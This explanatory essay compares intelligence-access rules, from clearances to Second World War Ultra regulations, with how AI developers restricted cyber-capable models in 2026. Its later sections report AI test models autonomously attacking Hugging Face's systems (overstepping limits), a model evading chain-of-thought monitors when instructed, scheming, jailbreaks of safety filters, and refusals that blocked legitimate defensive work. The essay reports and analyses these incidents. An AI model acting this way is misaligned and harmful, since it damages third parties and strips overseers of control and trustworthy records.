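# Restricting access to powerful AI models: lessons from secret intelligence advice

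## How access to secret advice is controlled

A restricted-access model is an AI model that its developer or a government lets only approved users query, or lets only them query without limits. The idea dates to at least 2019, when the AI company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. In 2026 it became a matter for governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI companies and the US government both deciding who gets the strongest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, without a shared standard for who should have access, how, or when.

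Governments have had a similar problem for much longer. Codebreaking, listening devices and searchable stores of intercepted messages all produce advice that can lose its value once the other side learns where it comes from. So states made rules about who could use these sources and what they could ask, and historians and official inquiries have since examined how well some of those rules worked. This history is most relevant to AI advisors, which are AI models that people consult for analysis, forecasts or recommendations and then act on, because an intelligence service does much the same job for a minister.

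### One report and five officials

Suppose an agency taps a foreign trade minister's telephone. An analyst writes a one-page report, based on one call, that the minister plans to walk out of next month's talks. The agency marks the report top secret. Five officials in the agency's own government might want to read it.

The press officer cannot read the intelligence from this telephone because they have no clearance, which is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets of a given level. The pensions officer has a top-secret clearance but is excluded by need to know, the rule that a cleared person sees a secret only if their task requires it. Pensions have nothing to do with the talks. The economist has the clearance and works on the talks every day. But the agency keeps everything from this telephone in a compartment, a group of secrets that has its own list of approved readers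 in addition to ordinary clearance, and the economist is not on the list. Of the five officials, only the chief negotiator and the desk officer for the country are on it. They are therefore recipients, people formally approved to receive this particular kind of secret intelligence. Whoever draws up the list is the gatekeeper, the person or office that decides who may use a capability, or whether anyone uses it at all.

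In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three conditions for reading classified information: a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Under the order, the executive branch determines who has a need to know, so a reader's rank or curiosity is not enough.

Clearance alone still leaves a large group of people. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) reports that about 4.2 million people held one in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at top secret. Compartments restrict access further. A directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), covers secrets that concern or derive from "intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes".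 Readers of these secrets need a separate approval and must sign for it. The executive order also allows "special access programs" for other exceptionally vulnerable secrets, but requires agencies to keep the number of such programs to an absolute minimum.

Security clearances are slow to obtain, and official data on the delays has been unreliable. Even the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took 172 days on average in fiscal 2019, against a goal of 114. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that much of the timing data reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. It checked 305 statistics from one quarter of 2024 and found that 191 were inaccurate or incomplete.

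In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head may show a secret to people without a security clearance. The President, the Vice President and members of Congress never need a clearance and so aren't vetted by investigators, because by tradition their office counts as proof of trustworthiness. Members of Congress must still show a need to know.

### Four limits

A gatekeeper can limit who may ask, what they may ask, who sees the answer, and what the readers may do with it. Restricting one of these without the others is more common than one might expect.

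Permission to read intelligence is separate from permission to request it. In the example, the negotiator may read what the telephone tap yields but may not tell the agency whose telephone to tap next. A query rule sets out what people may ask of a database or model, for what reason and with whose approval. Under such a rule, the desk officer might be allowed to search the recorded calls for anything about tariffs but not for the names of the negotiator's political rivals.

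The last limit is on what recipients may do with a document after reading it, since quoting it, forwarding it or acting on it can expose the source. Under the 2009 order, an agency may pass another agency's secret to a third agency if the new readers meet the usual conditions and the originator has not marked it as needing consent. For documents older than the order, the default is that the agency must get consent first. ODNI's directive lets agencies share older, unmarked intelligence within the executive branch without consent if they remove every reference to the source and anything from which a reader could infer it. The wartime rules for Ultra, the intelligence that came from broken enemy codes, also restricted how commanders could act on a message.

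The later sections compare the cases on these four limits. A system can be very strict about one limit and careless about the rest, so describing access only as "tightly controlled" doesn't show which limits were strict.

### Leaks, politicization and groupthink

Three kinds of failure recur, and the simplest is a leak. The executive order calls this "unauthorized disclosure" and defines it as communicating or physically transferring secret information to someone without authority to have it. The definition covers spying, passing secrets to a newspaper and revealing them in a careless email.

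Politicization means bending analysis, or the questions put to analysts, to suit what leaders want to hear. The American standard, in ODNI's *ICD 203*, is that assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for" a particular audience, agenda or policy view. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives a list of breaches from the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal that includes some subtle ones. Analysts may deliberately change a judgement to support a policy. After enough angry receptions, they may also drift towards conclusions that cause less trouble, without anyone giving an order. Policymakers can use procedure to steer what analysts produce. They can also pick the convenient one from several competing estimates, which are analysts' formal written judgements about what is or will be the case, without interfering with the analysts at all.

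The charge is hard to prove, partly because the evidence is secret. Wiggins (2025), in the *InterAgency Journal*, gives a recent American example. In July 2025 the government declassified an internal review of the intelligence assessment of the 2016 election. The CIA's director said that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment" at the time. The assessment's principal author, now retired, replied that nobody higher up had interfered with the findings on Russia, and in turn called the affair a political move to placate President Trump.

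Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit, closed group to agree too early and shut out doubt. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a theory of it in 1971, based on case studies of fiascos such as Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs. He listed insulation from outsiders among the causes, which is why the idea often comes up in discussions of compartments. *Groupthink* (Aldag 2022) reviews the evidence for the theory and finds little support. In 2000, an experiment by Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions: two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Some studies even found that close-knit groups dissent more. Aldag accepts the use of the word to mean excessive agreement-seeking, as long as people don't think this validates Janis's whole model. This section uses the word only in that limited sense.

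The main danger of a short list is that it can leave out someone who knows how to interpret the report, and this danger doesn't depend on psychology. The economist who was not on the list may have sat through six rounds of talks with this minister and know that he threatens to walk out before every one. Keeping her off the list made a leak a little less likely, but it also excluded the person who would have said that the report meant nothing.

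Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between leaks and unnoticed mistakes. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of leaking and a 20% chance of noticing that a given report is misleading. With two readers, the yearly chance of a leak is about 2%, and the chance that nobody notices a misleading report is 64%. With twenty readers, the chance of a leak rises to about 18%, and the chance that nobody notices falls to about 1%. This assumes that readers notice things independently. If all twenty trained together and defer to the same chief, they may catch little more than one of them would, but each can still leak. Adding readers therefore helps most when they think differently from the existing ones.

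Measures to prevent politicization and leaks have drawbacks. An agency that keeps its analysts well away from ministers protects the analysts from pressure, but they may end up talking mostly to each other. Limiting who reads an estimate to prevent leaks makes it easier for a leader to pick the convenient one, since fewer people know that another existed.

### Lending a model without handing it over

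An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer can give users this file to run on their own machines. Or the developer can keep the file, run the model on its own computers, and let users send questions and receive answers over the internet.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the second arrangement its standard name. Structured access means a controlled interaction between a user and a model, with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what and how. Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. The leading example at the time was GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations behind those of 2026.

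Shevlane's argument starts from a difference between facts and tools. A state can disclose how many warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. Software can't be divided this way, because anyone who knows enough to run it for good purposes also knows enough to run it for bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. Developers also cannot recall a published file, and anyone who has it can pass it on.

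A developer that keeps the weights has many more options. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe (such as pulling keywords out of a passage), those it banned (such as spam), and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could watch how customers used the model, cut off the ones who broke the rules, and change the rules later. It could also offer access tiers, which let some users ask a model things that others cannot. These measures limit who may ask and what they may ask. The developer has much less control over what happens to an answer once the user has it.

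One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer, which also has a product to sell. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies can set the rules for access, and that handing out copies would not share the power. Each user could do as they liked with the model but would have no say in how others used it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the scheme depend on an outside authority that barely existed in 2022. RUSI's 2026 essay still raises the questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those refused access.

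### Where the comparison with secret sources strains

The intelligence cases can mislead a reader who treats a model as just another telephone tap.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its entire capability, whereas a spy who steals the report on the trade minister gets one page and the agency still has its telephone tap. The thief can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards. Even a user who is only allowed to ask questions can collect the answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, which is one reason developers cap the number of queries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "model theft" and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks for this reason. Gatekeepers in the older cases did not face the second risk, because a recipient could not build a telephone tap by reading reports.

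A model also differs from a secret archive, which holds a fixed stock of documents, because it produces new answers. Classification applies to information that somebody has already reviewed and marked. The 2009 order's closest equivalent to a rule for AI output is its provision on compilations, which lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. An AI advisor could produce such a compilation in minutes for a user who did not know the result would be sensitive. Rules about who may see an answer would apply only after the model had produced it, so control would depend more on rules about who may ask and what they may ask.

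Finally, the model itself may be wrong, or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A telephone tap can also mislead, if the minister is bluffing or knows about it, but an AI advisor, unlike a tap, may have tendencies of its own. One is sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, which resembles politicization but doesn't require pressure from a politician. Another possibility is scheming, which Hurel and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned objectives. The closest parallel in intelligence is the double agent, and services guard against double agents by checking what they report against other sources.

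Checking a model requires giving people access to it. Outside testers may only need to ask it questions and read the replies, or they may need to inspect its internal workings, including the weights. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts in work funded by Google, describe a stalemate over this access. Developers withhold it because each tester adds to the risk of a leak, so testers lack the information they need to judge whether the model can be trusted.

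## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: AI models offered to chosen users in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model that they considered too good at breaking into software to release without limits. Anthropic at first gave its model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to its ordinary customers but kept the strongest hacking abilities for selected testers. These cases show how gatekeepers chose users and filtered questions, and how soon both methods had problems. They can't show whether a small group reasons well with a restricted AI advisor, because the companies' concern was cyberattacks.

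### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix such flaws before attackers could exploit them.

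The announcement named Anthropic and eleven other organisations: four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use the model only for defence, by searching for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software and by running simulated attacks. Anthropic offered free use worth up to $100 million.

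Anthropic chose these users, though it was also discussing the model with US officials. Its main criterion was how much other people's software depended on an organisation. This resembles need to know more than clearance, because it concerned the organisation's task, and the announcement described no vetting of the employees who would use the model. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted the case for restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

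On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the programme. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a more explicit criterion this time, that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic consulted existing partners, the security industry and the US government about the expansion. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those that got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

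By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the model was now finding flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them.

### The users who were not on the list

A handful of people in a private Discord chat group began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through one member's access as an Anthropic contractor, which they combined with information from an earlier leak at another company. Their use of the model became public two weeks later because the group talked to Bloomberg. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's finding that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

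The group does not seem to have done any harm. Its members told Bloomberg they had been "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. One also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

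The leak let the group use the model but did not give them its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. This is the main advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own computers, but the developer has to notice the intruders first. Whatever records Anthropic kept of who was using Mythos, it had not ended the group's access after two weeks.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. If each user has even a 1% chance per year of letting someone else in, a list of 1,000 users has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one leak within the year. The risk therefore depends on how many people work for the 50 organisations on the list, including contractors, who have been a weak point in government secrecy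 too. Lindner also said that China must already have got in. That is a guess, though an intelligence service can recruit a contractor.

Meanwhile the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting critical US networks, had no access. Tech Brew cites an Axios report that it was not part of Glasswing, although the National Security Agency, which handles the country's electronic eavesdropping, was already using Mythos. The White House was reportedly working on a version for other agencies. In the programme's first weeks, strangers had got in, and an agency whose job closely matched its stated purpose had been left out. Anthropic had not published a full list of members, so outsiders could not easily spot such omissions.

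### Fable, or the same model with fewer questions allowed

On 9 June Anthropic tried a second method, releasing the model Fable 5 to the general public and offering Glasswing members an upgrade, Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that both are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. When a Fable user asks about some high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system blocks the request and passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

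Glasswing dealt with a cyber risk by limiting who could use Mythos. This was blunt, because Mythos is a general-purpose model, and a historian or an economist with no interest in hacking could not use it at all. Fable instead limits what people can ask and leaves the rest of the model open to them, which is much better for someone who wants an AI advisor.

It depends, however, on software that can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one, and in cybersecurity the two often look the same because a defender and an attacker may both ask how a program could fail. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

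The filter can also let through what it should block. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks in Fable. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still said that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring.

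For that purpose Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and it admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". A query rule is hard to enforce without a log, but a log of questions put to an advisor can itself be sensitive. A company that asks about a planned merger, or a ministry that asks how far a rival would go in a negotiation, reveals a good deal just by asking. A developer that enforces its rules more strictly therefore learns more about what its customers are thinking.

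### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable became public, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identifies the sender as the Commerce Department, which used its powers over exports.

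Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everybody, and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had to do this to be sure of complying. The order sorted people by nationality, and Anthropic had no way to apply such a rule at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Even checking the nationality of everyone who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build a model into internal tools that send it requests automatically. A foreign employee who uses such a tool may count as receiving an export without ever opening an Anthropic account.

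A gatekeeper can apply a nationality rule when they have a list of named readers and can remove some of them. Glasswing had a list of organisations, but Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count.

The shutdown hurt the defenders Glasswing was supposed to help. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the ban. Some worked at Google, which sells competing models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, added that a blunt restriction could split teams that rely on foreign engineers and push people towards less transparent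 workarounds.

After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. Fable stayed off, as Constantin (2026) reported on 27 June in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials trusted the list of approved users more than Fable's safeguards. They were reportedly worried that someone could get around those safeguards, which isn't a concern with users who already have permission to go past them. In April and early June Anthropic had picked the users after talking to the government, but now it needed the government's approval to serve them.

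Fable did eventually return. By October it was again part of Anthropic's ordinary paid subscriptions.

### From a list of partners to three tiers

In August Anthropic began offering customers the results of Mythos without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. The company therefore offered Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. A customer points the product at code it owns and gets back a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an attack, and a person must approve every repair.

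This approach limits who sees the full output. The developer keeps it and gives the customer a finished extract, much as an intelligence agency may pass on a conclusion without its source. This works for software repairs because the customer can test a repair. It would work less well for an AI advisor, because a minister who receives only the conclusion of an analysis can't ask what would change it or which assumption it depends on most.

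On 6 October Anthropic replaced the list of partners with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each of which gives access to Mythos with some of the cyber safeguards relaxed:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
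| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

These rules are much closer to a clearance system than Glasswing's were. An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants one of the upper two tiers must attest that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices, and it may add only people from the team named in its application. The rules also include a form of need to know. The top tier is for teams that test systems such as those in power stations by attacking them, so running a power station does not by itself qualify a company. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier, and Anthropic reviews every application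 for it "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

Some limits apply to all three tiers. Anthropic bans extortion, physical damage, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and by default it keeps users' data to look for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

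In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos, but by October a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply. On 30 November Anthropic extended the programme to verified security teams in the US public sector, through a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that meets the rules for arms-related data. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) also gives the best available figure for what the restricted period achieved: some of the participating organisations reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This figure doesn't settle whether the restriction was right, because nobody knows what the excluded organisations would have found, or what attackers would have done, with the same model.

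### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relied mainly on limiting questions from the start. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach this level.

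OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers", which a spokesperson described as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The public version followed quickly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, and paying customers "in the coming days".

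Those first organisations belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders. In August OpenAI had divided Daybreak into two tiers for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue removed some of the outer safeguards from the ordinary model, and Daybreak Red gave access to a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary model responded to 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

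OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, shows that Blue helps users prove that a flaw is real. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a small demonstration of a flaw. With Blue, it completed 92%, and its completion of simulated attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. It still completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests, so an access tier can be quite narrow.

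### Approval, monitoring and refusals

The system card is fairly open about how OpenAI controls Astra. An internal group of safety advisers made a recommendation about the launch based on a confidential report, and the company's leadership decided. Organisations can apply for trusted access for their teams, and individuals can apply after proving their identity. Individuals who want Blue must also turn on extra account security. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict high-risk entities and places, but doesn't name them.

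Several systems monitor users' requests. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies the kind of help the answer would give and blocks the dangerous kinds. After repeated attempts, OpenAI may review an account, make the model refuse more of its requests, or ban it. According to the card, a user can also combine individually harmless steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. The rule on compilations in the American classification system addresses the same problem, which judging one question at a time does not solve.

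Another monitor reads Astra's own actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can pause or end a task if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions, but because it runs while Astra works, some harm may happen first. OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task, because it kept its existing commitments not to retain certain customers' data. Anthropic, by contrast, required Fable's customers to accept 30 days of data storage.

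OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The overview stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, a written record of an advisor's reasoning is a less useful check if the advisor, whether a person or an AI, can choose what goes into it.

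Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to handle the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Fried (2026) noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already run into this problem in July. While dealing with a cyberattack, it asked Anthropic's models for help, and they refused. Forlini reports that it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. This seems to be the most serious practical argument against strict question filters, because legitimate users who are refused can switch to a model with no access controls, and so can determined attackers.

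OpenAI continued on this path in November, when it introduced a specialist model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which security teams apply for through Daybreak. Its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also carries the Critical rating. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that the model had solved the hardest simulated network of the UK's AI Security Institute in all 12 runs. The institute tested it with the safeguards off, so the result includes capability that the filters normally block, and an ordinary subscriber should get much less.

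### Who should decide

The US government has never published the June directive or its reasons, so its case must be inferred. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. If that jailbreak gave any subscriber the powers of Mythos, foreign intelligence services would have had them too, and quick action would have been reasonable. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning how dangerous those powers were. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post that Kahn quotes.

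Anthropic replied that the evidence it had seen was trivial. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, known ones. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases by every leading developer would stop. Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public evidence, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

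The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Lawyers also had doubts about the order. Its most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product. It was also unclear why the order singled out Anthropic, and some observers suspected a link to the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. In partial defence of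 the government, Just Security says that one-off private orders may be the department's only tool without broader rules on AI safety.

Secret orders could also discourage developers from voluntarily letting the government test their new models, which is how it learns much of what it knows about them. A legal expert quoted anonymously by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would keep cooperating if it thought the tests were inaccurate and could still get its product banned.

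Giving the choice of users back to the companies would not remove the problem of favouritism, because organisations will lobby whoever controls access. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and it described the two AI companies as a new centre of power in the security industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, fears that if the government is in charge, firms will start "competing for political favors" instead of for customers.

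The lists favour a few firms. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were all launch partners in Glasswing, and in August OpenAI allowed all three, among others, to build its cyber models into their products. A smaller rival with neither model has to compete against firms that have both. Axios left open whether members would pull ahead this way, and noted that selective access lets the AI companies charge for what they ration. The lists favour some states too. Glasswing's outside launch partners were all American, and Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The June directive went further and shut out the allies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that a government that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China would ban the British from using American models.

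In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. By October, the company and the US government were jointly reviewing applicants to the top tier of its programme. The published rules set out what applicants must prove, but not how the government weighs that evidence. Giving the state a regular part in the decision is an improvement on intervening by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, but it still falls short of the transparent legal process that Anthropic asked for.

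### Models that stay inside the company

A developer uses each of its models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview for weeks before it announced Glasswing. Access lists and question filters for customers do not restrict this early internal use.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises, with the usual safeguards off, when the models planned and carried out a real attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out for a week. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. Nobody outside the company could have applied to use the unreleased model, or objected to how OpenAI was using it, because nobody outside knew it existed.

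OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its internal rules. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra, limited who could access them, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also required Astra to pass an alignment test before employees could use it, and restricted that use at first. These are sensible rules, but OpenAI wrote them, applies them and judges whether it has kept them. If the company used such a model to advise on its own strategy, the same people would control the questions, the answers and the log.

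The June directive restricted access within a company by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos and Fable. But restricting employees by nationality would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models acted without anyone at the company telling them to.

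## Ultra: rules for using broken German and Japanese codes

The AI companies' rules mostly cover who may use a model and what those users may ask. In the Second World War, the British and American armed forces worried most about what people did with the intelligence they received. They were reading many of their enemies' most secret radio messages, and one commander who acted too obviously on a message could have led the enemy to change its codes on every front. So they wrote detailed rules about how recipients could act on the intelligence.

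### What Ultra was

Ultra was the code word for intelligence from the enemy's best-protected ciphers. The most famous were those of Enigma, the machine German forces used to scramble their radio messages. In June 1943, the War Department, which ran the US Army, approved an agreement that gave Britain the main responsibility for German and Italian army and air force ciphers, and the United States the main responsibility for Japanese ones (War Department, 1943). The British did this work at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London that housed the Government Code and Cypher School during the war.

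Decrypted messages still needed a good deal of interpretation. Alexander Mackenzie, a senior member of Bletchley Park's Naval Section, later wrote part of the classified official history. *Factors affecting the Use of Sigint*, by the blogger siginthistorian (2023), includes an extract in which he warned that the sender of a message could be mistaken or lying. An anti-aircraft battery that reported "no damage" after an air raid might be describing its own guns rather than the target. The Allies never intercepted everything, so he thought it unsafe to dismiss a possibility just because no decrypt mentioned it. German units assembled under radio silence for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, which took the Allies by surprise.

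### Passing off decrypts as a spy's reports

At first Britain hid the source even from many people who read the intelligence. In the French campaign of 1940, British and French headquarters received decrypts rewritten as reports from secret agents. According to Mackenzie, the headquarters never used these reports effectively.

USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, an American review from the early 1950s, records what the British codebreaker John Tiltman remembered of this period. Some readers knew the real source and used the reports properly. Others guessed the source and sometimes misused the reports, and Bletchley Park had no control over these people. The rest threw the reports away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". Brigadier Williams, who became the intelligence chief of Britain's 21st Army Group, thought that pretending the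 reports came from agents was bad for security too, because people discussed agents' reports less carefully.

Some commanders knew the truth by 1941, and Britain had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943. USCIB attributes the change to unexplained political reasons rather than to any failure of the disguise. Under the later system, a small number of people were told exactly what they were reading and had to sign for it.

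### Getting onto the list

The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (July 1944) set out this system for the Pacific and Asia. The rules for Europe, from March 1944, were much the same.

Ultra normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army, or of an air force of equivalent rank. The commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers there could receive it. At an army group or higher, the senior planning, signals and signals intelligence officers could as well. In exceptional circumstances, a theatre commander could extend Ultra to a division fighting independently, but only to its commander, its chief of staff and two senior staff officers.

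Holding one of these posts made an officer eligible for Ultra, but nobody had a right to it "solely by reason of the post which he holds". When a new officer took over an eligible post, the commander had to either personally guarantee that he was reliable or apply for approval, to Washington for an American officer or to London for a British one. For anyone outside the listed posts, the commander had to apply and give reasons. Before he could see any messages, the new recipient also had to learn where the intelligence came from, go through the security rules with a briefing officer, and sign a form promising to obey them.

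An officer who left the post lost access automatically and signed an undertaking to that effect. Under the regulations, it was also highly undesirable to move him to a job where the enemy might capture him. Each headquarters kept a current list of its recipients and sent every change to Washington or London. The recipients were therefore listed as individuals, whereas Anthropic's first list for Mythos was a list of organisations.

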